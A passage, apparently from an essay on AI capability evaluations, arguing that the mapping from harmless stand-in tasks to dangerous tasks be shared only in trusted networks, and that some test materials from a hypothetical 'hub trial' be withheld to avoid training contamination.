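Harmless stand-in tasks avoid most, but not all, of this difficulty. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to publish how similar each stand-in is to other tasks, so that studies can build on one another. This is a good idea for pairs of harmless tasks, but a public list of the exercises that best predict success at a dangerous task could also serve as a training plan. Evaluators should therefore share which stand-ins predict which dangerous tasks only within the trusted networks, even when the stand-ins themselves are harmless.

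The evaluator could publish nearly everything from the hub trial, including the hub drawing, the mechanic's checklist and the anonymised results. It would withhold the drawing of the invented mechanism and some of the comprehension questions, because later models might otherwise be trained on them.
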